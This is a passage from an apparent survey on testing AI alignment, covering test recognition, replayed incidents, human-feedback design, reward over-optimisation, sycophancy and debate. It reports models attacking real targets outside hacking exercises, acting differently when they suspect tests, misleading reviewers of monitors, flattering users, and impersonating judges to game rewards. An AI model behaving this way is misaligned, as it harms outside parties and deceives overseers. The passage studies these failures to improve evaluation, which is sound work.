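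Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This shows that the method can work on a model deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. In ordinary models, the adjustment may also alter the behaviour directly.

Feng and colleagues examined that possibility in QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model. They compared its internal activity in sentences that mentioned a test with that in the rest of the same reasoning, and selected the 5,000 units whose activity differed most. They then fixed those units at their average activity in sentences that didn't mention a test. Across the models they studied, this reduced the share of answers that mentioned a test to at most 1.4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen units had little effect.

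QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of remarks about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of this fall, and refusals fell even in answers that would not have mentioned a test. Some of the selected units also contribute directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned and the remarks stayed rare. The loss of unspoken test recognition may explain some of the remaining fall.

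A model that notices its conduct is being checked may become more careful, but recognising a test can also make behaviour worse if the model concludes that its surroundings are fictional. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulated hacking exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of a related experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. It might have attacked only because it thought the targets were fictional, or it might attack real ones too.

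### What the 2026 incidents add

During several hacking tests in 2026, models attacked real people and organisations outside the exercise. In its September assessment of four such cases, Anthropic withdrew part of its earlier explanation, that its models had believed the targets were simulated. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said.

Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the results of the model's actions one at a time and judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence after only 1% of its actions, and more often described the results as part of a simulation.

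Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, which rose to about 88% when Anthropic added signs that the surroundings were real. With or without those signs, the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays. A line stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet stopped the planned attack, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

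In research that AISI released in October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed a different incident, starting from a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces included. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

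Anthropic's single line may have had more effect partly because of where it appeared. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of which systems the model could target stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Järviniemi and colleagues put their statements in the summary, where the model's later activity might have outweighed them.

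Both investigations are evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 would have behaved well if it had known its targets were real. They also suggest that convincing a model that its surroundings are real may not change a test's result.

Good behaviour in newer models is hard to explain. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, but it wrote more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, which the researchers think may explain part of the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the tests.

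Anthropic has some independent evidence that training improves behaviour, since adding more alignment exercises reduced a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing its task. But a low attack rate in simulation could result either from training or from the model recognising the test. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

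### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to remove the signs that a system is being tested. If a hospital suspects that the "TEST" prefix on record numbers affects an agent's behavior, it can run the same tasks with and without the prefix. Suppose the agent opens files unnecessarily in 2% of runs with the prefix and 10% without it. About 135 runs of each kind would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

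This works only for signs that someone suspects. An agent might instead recognise a test by its tidy folders, its lack of spelling mistakes or patients who each have exactly one problem. Using real instructions and code, as Kissane and colleagues did for coding audits, removes many such signs at once, although their transcripts still didn't pass for real ones most of the time.

Tests of dangerous behaviour should be realistic only up to a point. The hacking incidents involved real targets because testers had left internet access on, by mistake or on purpose, which put people outside the test at risk. Testers need to make a scenario look real without letting the model affect anything outside it.

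### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. The developer removes the original model's last answer from a conversation and has the new model write its own. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this method in 2025. The user's requests are genuine, so the new model has fewer signs that it is being tested.

Some signs remain in the earlier answers. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in real conversations, and models still rated conversations in which Claude had written the original answers as more real than those from GPT or Gemini. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real conversations from the same family of models when measuring recognition.

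Replays can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic warns that a model restarted partway through an incident may continue misbehaviour that is already in the transcript. Replays cover only situations that have already come up. If the agent uses tools, someone has to simulate what happens after its new answer, which can introduce new clues that this is a test. Replaying hospital patients' messages also raises a privacy question, since the patients may not have agreed to that use.

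### Reading internal activity

Agents A and B differ internally because only B has to check the record number before deciding what to do. Santos-Grueiro therefore argues that recording a system's internal activity along with its actions could distinguish systems that behave identically in a test. His theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only behaviour.

Internal evidence can also mislead testers. An agent that misbehaves only after reading a secret phrase might show nothing unusual until the phrase appears. Another agent might recognize the "TEST" prefix but make the same decisions without it. A tool that detects recognition would flag this harmless agent, so a tester would still have to check whether recognition changes the agent's behavior.

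The simplest such tool is a probe, a formula that converts internal activity into a score. Feng and colleagues' probe scored a text about testing higher than one about real use roughly 81% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare averages but would produce many errors on individual cases.

Anthropic used two more elaborate tools to examine its incidents. One produces a plain-language description of the model's internal activity, and the other measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Because the first tool can produce false descriptions, Anthropic gives more weight to a finding when both tools support it, but says the results can still be hard to interpret with confidence.

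Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting reasoning and answers, but both can mislead. One new monitor that reads written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims that the surroundings were simulated. The model's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers it was told were private.

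Developers of commercial models usually do not give outside testers access to a model's internal activity. A hospital that buys such a model would have to rely on the developer's account of what it found using tools that examine this activity.

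## Collecting human judgements and deciding whose count

A hospital can also ask people whether its records agent behaves acceptably. The hospital has to decide who judges, what question they answer, which cases they see and what result counts as a pass. Any of these choices can change whether the agent passes.

### Ratings, comparisons and acceptance

Raters might score each answer from 1 to 5, pick the better of two answers, or say whether an action is acceptable. Developers who train language models often collect comparisons and turn them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score, r, and predicts how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

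P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 for A predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these predictions, so no particular score means that an answer is acceptable. An answer can score higher than all the alternatives and still be unacceptable if they are worse.

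The model also produces the same difference of 1 whether everyone leans slightly towards A and would choose it 73% of the time, or 73% of people always choose A and 27% always choose B. To tell these situations apart, the hospital has to ask the same people more than once.

When people are asked whether each answer is acceptable, they can approve several answers or none. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts this way. One prompt was about the year of Malaysia's independence. Some people date it to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard one of these answers.

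Three people judged the answers to each prompt, and 79% of prompts had at least two answers that were each accepted by a majority. This figure is weaker evidence of shared but differing viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended a discarded answer on coherent local or cultural grounds.

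### Judging the explanation as well

People who see only an action may approve it without knowing that the system had a bad reason for it. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* that a critic accept or reject both the behaviour and the explanation.

In one example, a self-driving car has learned from drivers who always stopped for a pedestrian walking dogs, but the examples never included a dog on its own. A reward function that favours stopping for "pedestrians with dogs" fits them as well as one that favours stopping for "pedestrians or dogs", and a critic who only watched the car stop would approve of either. The car's explanation of its reward attributes 0.5 to the combination of pedestrian and dogs, 0.25 to the pedestrian and only 0.15 to the dogs. The critic rejects this explanation because such a car might not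 stop for a stray dog. The car then offers the explanation a different reward function would give, and the critic picks the better of the two.

Each choice between two explanations rules out reward functions whose explanations look more like the rejected one. According to Mahmud and colleagues, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a choice between two random explanations halves the remaining ambiguity, so seven choices remove 99% of it. In five small test domains, systems trained this way generally avoided risky areas better than systems that learned from behaviour alone.

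The method works because a program calculates each explanation from the reward function. A language model's account of its reasons has no such connection to how it made the decision, and in Freedman and Toni's experiments the account often didn't match the way the decision was made. A critic could therefore accept a sensible explanation for a decision that the model made for other reasons.

### Which answers people see

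Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Some people struggling with a loss would want a chatbot's reply to draw on their faith, and others would want a secular reply. If all the candidate replies are secular, we can't tell how many people wanted a religious one, even from a unanimous choice.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India answers written to reflect different values, then compared their choices with what 21 language models wrote by default. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range those answers covered. When a model wrote four independent answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of these sets included an answer that reflected traditional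 values.

Zhang and colleagues remedied this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", and the share with a traditional answer rose to 60%. A hospital could do the same with its agent's possible actions, and include some that the agent would never propose.

### Sample size and the pass mark

If a share p of n randomly chosen people approve, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

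1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 70% approval, the margin of error is 9 percentage points for 100 people, 4.5 for 400 and 2.2 for 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many people. A hospital that requires 65% approval should fix that threshold in advance and require the whole range within the margin to lie above it. Approval of 70% from 100 people would fall short, because the range extends down to 61%. The hospital also has to base the margin on the number of people rather than judgements, so 100 people who each judge 20 cases count as a sample of 100.

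The formula covers only the population from which the hospital drew its sample. Suppose an online survey can reach 80% of patients, of whom 75% approve, while only 25% of the rest would approve. True approval is 65%, but a larger survey only brings the estimate closer to 75%. If the hospital knows nothing about the patients it can't reach, it can conclude only that approval is between 60% and 80%, however many reachable patients it surveys.

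In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects the outcome. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They then let random groups of participants choose one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that other people disliked. A group of 100 white Americans appeared to choose slightly better for the US population as a whole than a representative group of 100 did, but worse for people who were not white. Judging groups by average satisfaction alone could therefore favour the less representative one.

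No model suited everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the top choice only 45% of the time when people compared it with three others. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were English-speaking online workers and disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the study may miss the views of people who differ most from them.

### Raters who contradict themselves

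A precise average of people's ratings is of little use if the same people would answer differently tomorrow. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing data for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One participant in the PRISM dataset gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Participants often rated several answers side by side, so the alternatives on screen may explain some of these swings.

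In another dataset, people rated how harmful a request was from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing but used different words, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the removed raters tended to give lower harm scores. The remaining raters were not necessarily right. Someone who scores every request at 100 is perfectly consistent, and such raters could account for part of the difference in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

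A hospital can at least measure the problem by repeating a few cases later in the session with different wording. If many people reverse their verdicts, the hospital should rewrite the question before recruiting more raters.

### Separating training feedback from test feedback

Developers cannot use the same judgements to train a system and to check it. A reward model may have memorised its training comparisons, so agreement with them does not show that it can predict new comparisons. The hospital should set aside some judgements made by people who took no part in the training, about cases the developers have not seen.

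Held-back feedback also loses value each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of an agent would each win 60% approval from the whole population, and a developer tests each with 100 people. The highest score will probably be about 69%, purely by luck. The hospital should therefore test the chosen version again with new people.

Training creates a further difficulty because people can compare only behaviour that the current policy produces. A change to the reward model leads to a new policy, whose behaviour may be of a kind that nobody has judged. PARL, the training method from Chakraborty and colleagues, handles this as two linked problems. Let ν stand for the settings of the reward model and θ for those of the policy:

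- **Lower level:** find θ\*(ν), the policy that earns the most reward according to ν.
- **Upper level:** find the ν that best predicts which of two attempts people prefer, when θ\*(ν) produces the attempts.

Earlier methods adjusted ν as if the attempts that people compare would stay the same. PARL calculates how a small change in ν would alter the policy and therefore those attempts. In simulated robot tasks, PARL reduced the number of samples needed by up to 63%. In one task, a robot trained with PARL learned to open a door, while one trained with an earlier method got stuck.

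A good result at the upper level, which Chakraborty and colleagues describe as testing for alignment, does not certify the policy. They prove that the average squared slope of the upper-level objective shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds of training. A slope near zero means only that small changes no longer help, which can happen far from the best solution. The proof also assumes the program can calculate these slopes exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them from samples.

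Even the best possible score at the upper level would show only that the reward model predicts people's choices. If a robot makes two bad attempts at a task and one is obviously worse, people's choice between them is easy to predict, but they may approve of neither. Because the experiments used a simulated teacher, they do not show how well PARL works when people disagree. To check the finished policy, someone still has to show its behaviour to new people and ask whether they accept it.

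### Reward models as stand-in judges

A reward model can score millions of answers, far more than a human panel could read. Researchers test how well it replaces human judges by giving it sets of answers whose correct ranking they already know. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, one of the strongest open reward models. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on answers that differ in style, using prompts that each make one style the right choice, such as a request to explain armed robbery to teenagers.

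| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choose the better of two answers | 50% | 97.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Choose the best of four answers | 25% | 87.6% |
| JudgeBench | Choose the correct one of two answers | 50% | 76.4% |
| RMGAP | Choose the better-suited of two answers | 50% | 70.0% (best model) |
| RMGAP | Choose the best-suited of four answers | 25% | 49.3% (best model) |

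The highest scores come from benchmarks that assume one answer is better for everyone. Scores fall when the right answer depends on what a particular user wants, though one benchmark of this kind, RMGAP, tests sensitivity to style more than to values because language models wrote its prompts and answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar limit. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well models judge whether agents have completed tasks on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 89.7%, just short of the roughly 90% that developers commonly want before using a judge in training.

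A good benchmark score is also a poor guide to social bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 24 models' RewardBench scores with their behaviour on other tests. Higher-scoring models tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but gender stereotypes less (−0.37). Leading models preferred answers that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, and answers that confirmed stereotypes about gender and occupation. These opposite tendencies can cancel out, so a model with an average bias near zero may still be biased in every category.

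The wording of the test also affects the results. One reward model picked the morally acceptable action in 39.4% of pairs under one prompt and in 99.6% under another, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn against reading such differences as differences in moral judgement.

Reward models may also favour some people's opinions over others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older open models with answers to American opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, including people from the South and people with less formal education. Instructing a model to take a group's perspective did not reliably correct this. A hospital that uses a reward model as a judge should compare the model's verdicts with those of the hospital's patients, separately for each group that matters.

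### How much people disagree

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. People who rated the same answer gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. That figure includes one-point differences on a five-point scale, so it overstates how often people seriously disagreed.

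*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that raters took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compare the same two answers. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice will still disagree with 30% of them. Better reward models cannot remove this limit unless they are given information about whose preference they are predicting.

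Some of the disagreement is between social groups. In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. But members of the same group also disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. A rater's gender is therefore a weak predictor of how they will judge a particular answer.

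Differences between regions can disappear in a national figure. Chua and colleagues cite a survey in which 49% of young Malaysians favoured keeping privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment.

Majority voting removes disagreement between raters from the data. Suppose 30% of people object to each of 1,000 answers. If three random people vote on each answer, about 784 answers pass. With 101 voters, almost all pass, and a developer who sees only the verdicts cannot tell that anyone objected.

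Ali and colleagues found that models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. Keeping every rating also provided around three times as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. A hospital checking an AI system has a simpler reason to keep individual judgements, since it can calculate a majority from them later but can't recover the objections from a majority verdict.

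### When 70% approve and one group objects

Suppose the records agent writes a summary for every clinic a patient visits, and always includes any psychiatric history, even for a broken wrist. The hospital asks 1,000 patients whether this is acceptable:

| Patients | Number asked | Approve | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 900 | 675 | 75% |
| Psychiatric history | 100 | 25 | 25% |
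| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

The overall margin of error is under 3 points, so the agent comfortably passes the 65% mark. But most of those who approved risk nothing from the practice, and three-quarters of the people whose history it reveals reject it. A larger sample would confirm both results.

A survey of 100 patients would probably have missed the problem, because it would have included about ten people with a psychiatric history, and the margin of error for their approval would have been around 27 points. The hospital can instead recruit 400 people from this group, which cuts the margin to about 4 points, then weight their answers at 10% when it calculates overall approval.

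The hospital could also ask about alternatives, such as a second version of the agent that lists only psychiatric medicines that might interact with the new treatment. If 68% of the other patients and 70% of the affected group accept it, overall approval is 68.2%. Under a rule that picks the highest overall approval, the hospital would keep the first version, which leads by less than two points. If the rule also required half of each affected group to approve, the hospital would choose the second.

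Such a rule gives every listed group a veto, so the hospital has to justify which groups it lists. It might give people with a psychiatric history a veto over who reads that history, but not give doctors a veto over a rule against browsing files out of curiosity. The hospital has to decide whose objections should prevail, because the survey can only show who objects.

### Panels, group reports and public principles

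A representative panel matches the population on features such as age, gender and region, so the hospital doesn't hear only from people who are easy to recruit. It need not cost much. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £16,000 for 1,500 people. But the panel has to represent the right population, and a national sample may differ greatly from one hospital's patients. Even a perfectly representative panel would have approved the psychiatric summaries by 70% to 30%.

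Reporting results by group would have exposed that problem, but it can also raise false alarms. Suppose the true approval rate is 60% in each of 20 groups, and the hospital asks 30 people from each. There is about an 87% chance that measured approval will fall below half in at least one group. The hospital should name the groups that matter before it sees the results, and recruit enough people from each. Because members of the same demographic group disagree so much, it should also define groups by how the system affects people. Age and gender would not have identified the patients who objected to the summaries.

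The public can draft principles that set limits before anyone votes on a particular system. A principle such as "show staff only what they need for the treatment" could protect patients with a psychiatric history even if most other patients would approve the summaries. Anthropic tried aligning a language model with public input in 2023. PRISM's participants each wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave, with common themes including being factual and avoiding harm.

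Agreement on such themes leaves much unsettled. When Kirk and colleagues asked people how important various qualities were in a model, factual answers scored close to 90 out of 100, with little disagreement. Reflecting the user's values averaged 54, and opinions varied widely. The priorities people stated beforehand also correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. People who draft a principle should therefore apply it to real cases before they adopt it. They might discover, for instance, that they disagree about whether a doctor treating a broken wrist "needs" to know about a patient's depression.

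The hospital could combine the three by asking the public to draft limits, testing the agent against them with a panel that includes extra members of the affected groups, and publishing each group's results. These steps don't settle what to do when groups still disagree. Tzeng and Dignum call combining people's values a normative problem, not merely an optimisation problem, and Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule avoids it. If the hospital overrides a group's objection, it should record who made that decision and why, so that the people affected can challenge it.

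## When people approve of behaviour they should reject

The patients who approved of the psychiatric summaries and those who objected were disagreeing, since both groups knew what the agent was doing and judged it differently. A patient who approves a summary because it looks complete, when it leaves out a penicillin allergy, has made an error. One way to tell error from disagreement is to point out what the person missed. Someone who then withdraws their approval was wrong by their own standards, while someone who still approves disagrees. Some answers are neither errors nor disagreements, because people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

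Asking more people cancels out errors only if most people get the case right. A majority of 101 raters will almost always spot a fault if each has a 70% chance of spotting it, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

### How approval rises without improvement

Suppose 60% of an agent's summaries are correct, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the faulty ones. Overall approval is 54% + 16%, or 70%. Developers then train the agent to win more approval, which it could do by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder to see. If reviewers come to approve 65% of the faulty summaries, overall approval rises to 80%, although the agent is no more accurate.

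Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leads people to approve of behaviour they should reject. They distinguish what developers want (correct answers), what people approve in limited time, and what the reward model scores highly. Training optimises only the reward model's score. But a reward model trained on people's judgements also learns their blind spots, so answers that exploit its weaknesses may fool people too.

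In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could test with their own cases. The evaluators did not know whether they were seeing the model before or after RLHF.

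| Task and source of the training score | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward model built for the reading task, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

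The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the student accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3%.

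The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result. RLHF as such does not explain it either, because models trained on the correct answers improved and misled people far less often. However, the models were small even for 2024, and the programming score only simulated human review. People given an hour per answer might have caught many more of the errors.

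Wen and colleagues also tried a probe of the model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on those from their model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that such a failure shows only that the probe does not transfer to the new task. The model may still have some internal sign that its answer is wrong.

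The same pattern appears in later work on other kinds of text. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test about products for sale, it also substantially increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. On political questions the increases were smaller, between about 4% and 10%.

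### Flattery

People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that evaluators were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Researchers call the resulting flattery and excessive agreement "sycophancy".

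Even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard mathematical version, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a lead of 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that flattered users in 10% of its answers would then do so in 45%. With β at 0.05, it would do so in 86%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link biased preference data to this kind of drift.

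In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

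Before its release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking future releases because of such concerns, even when the measurements look good.

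The users' approval was part of the problem, so adding more users to the trial would not have helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI admitted it had given too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings, which led to dissatisfaction over time. A user who enjoys one flattering answer may feel differently after a week of them.

### When the score rises and quality falls

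A reward model's score usually tracks quality at first, because the easiest ways to raise it are real improvements. Once the model being trained has made those improvements, it can raise its score further only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher score means lower true quality. It cites a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used one reward model as the "true" standard, trained a policy on an imperfect copy of it, and reached that stage.

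*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to answer medical questions. During training, a cheap AI judge scored each answer by the weighted share of checklist items it satisfied. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge not used in training graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The stronger judge's score then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

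Even if the stronger judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient, that bias would not make its score fall while the other score rises. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learned shortcuts that satisfied items common to many checklists. For example, a tidy bulleted summary can earn credit for "well-organized" regardless of its content. They made these shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random part of each checklist at every step. With about half the items ignored, the score on science questions late in training averaged 57.4%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training. It still fell 16 points from its peak, so the method slowed the decline but did not stop it.

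Accuracy can also start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and tested it on 84 held-out examples. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, while a measure of how lawyerly the answers looked rose from 0.89 to 0.94. A client who judged the model by its style would have thought it was improving.

Over-optimisation is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors matter when they favour some kinds of behaviour over others, as when a reward model scores confident answers too high.

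### Asking another model for criticism

If people miss errors because they have too little time or knowledge, a second model could help find them. In the simplest version, a critic model reads an answer and writes objections, and a judge reads both before deciding whether to accept the answer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with and without a critic. A weaker, fixed model judged the solutions. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the model learned to fool the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers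 reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Critics that did not train alongside the solver gave little or no benefit.

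Since the judge was a model, the experiment does not show how well critiques help people, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which people working with CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, did not do better than the model alone.

Jain and colleagues' experiments suggest that people's accuracy depends heavily on what the assistant shows them. People checked facts in AI-written sentences, and the researchers analysed the results for 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was unsure. When people saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did well where it was right, but significantly worse than unassisted people where it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where its verdict was right and did not fall where it was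 wrong.

Unassisted raters got better with practice, and in a later round the quotations no longer helped. By then, showing the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence made people less accurate overall. A hospital should therefore have the critic point to the line in the patient's record that contradicts a summary, leave the verdict to the reviewer, and regularly check that reviewers still do better with the critic's help.

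### Debate between models

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Supporters expect honest debaters to have an advantage because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Researchers often compare debate with a setup in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Someone who reads an AI system's defence of its own work is in much the same position as that judge.

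In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, moving it from 61.4% to 60.0%. But when the adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had begun with the right one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end.

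In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge claims about little-known technologies, selecting participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser. The rise after debate is statistically significant. But the debate group started lower, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance because each group had only about 80 or 90 people. Combining participants' votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

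Debate was less reliable when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who want debate to replace human reviewers therefore need to test it with the judge they plan to use.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a document, and can quote it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, both debaters had reference sources. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debate as a way of scoring answers for training. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, it found that debate without further training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, showing people AI arguments for opposing sides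 did not improve their accuracy.

### Splitting a task into parts

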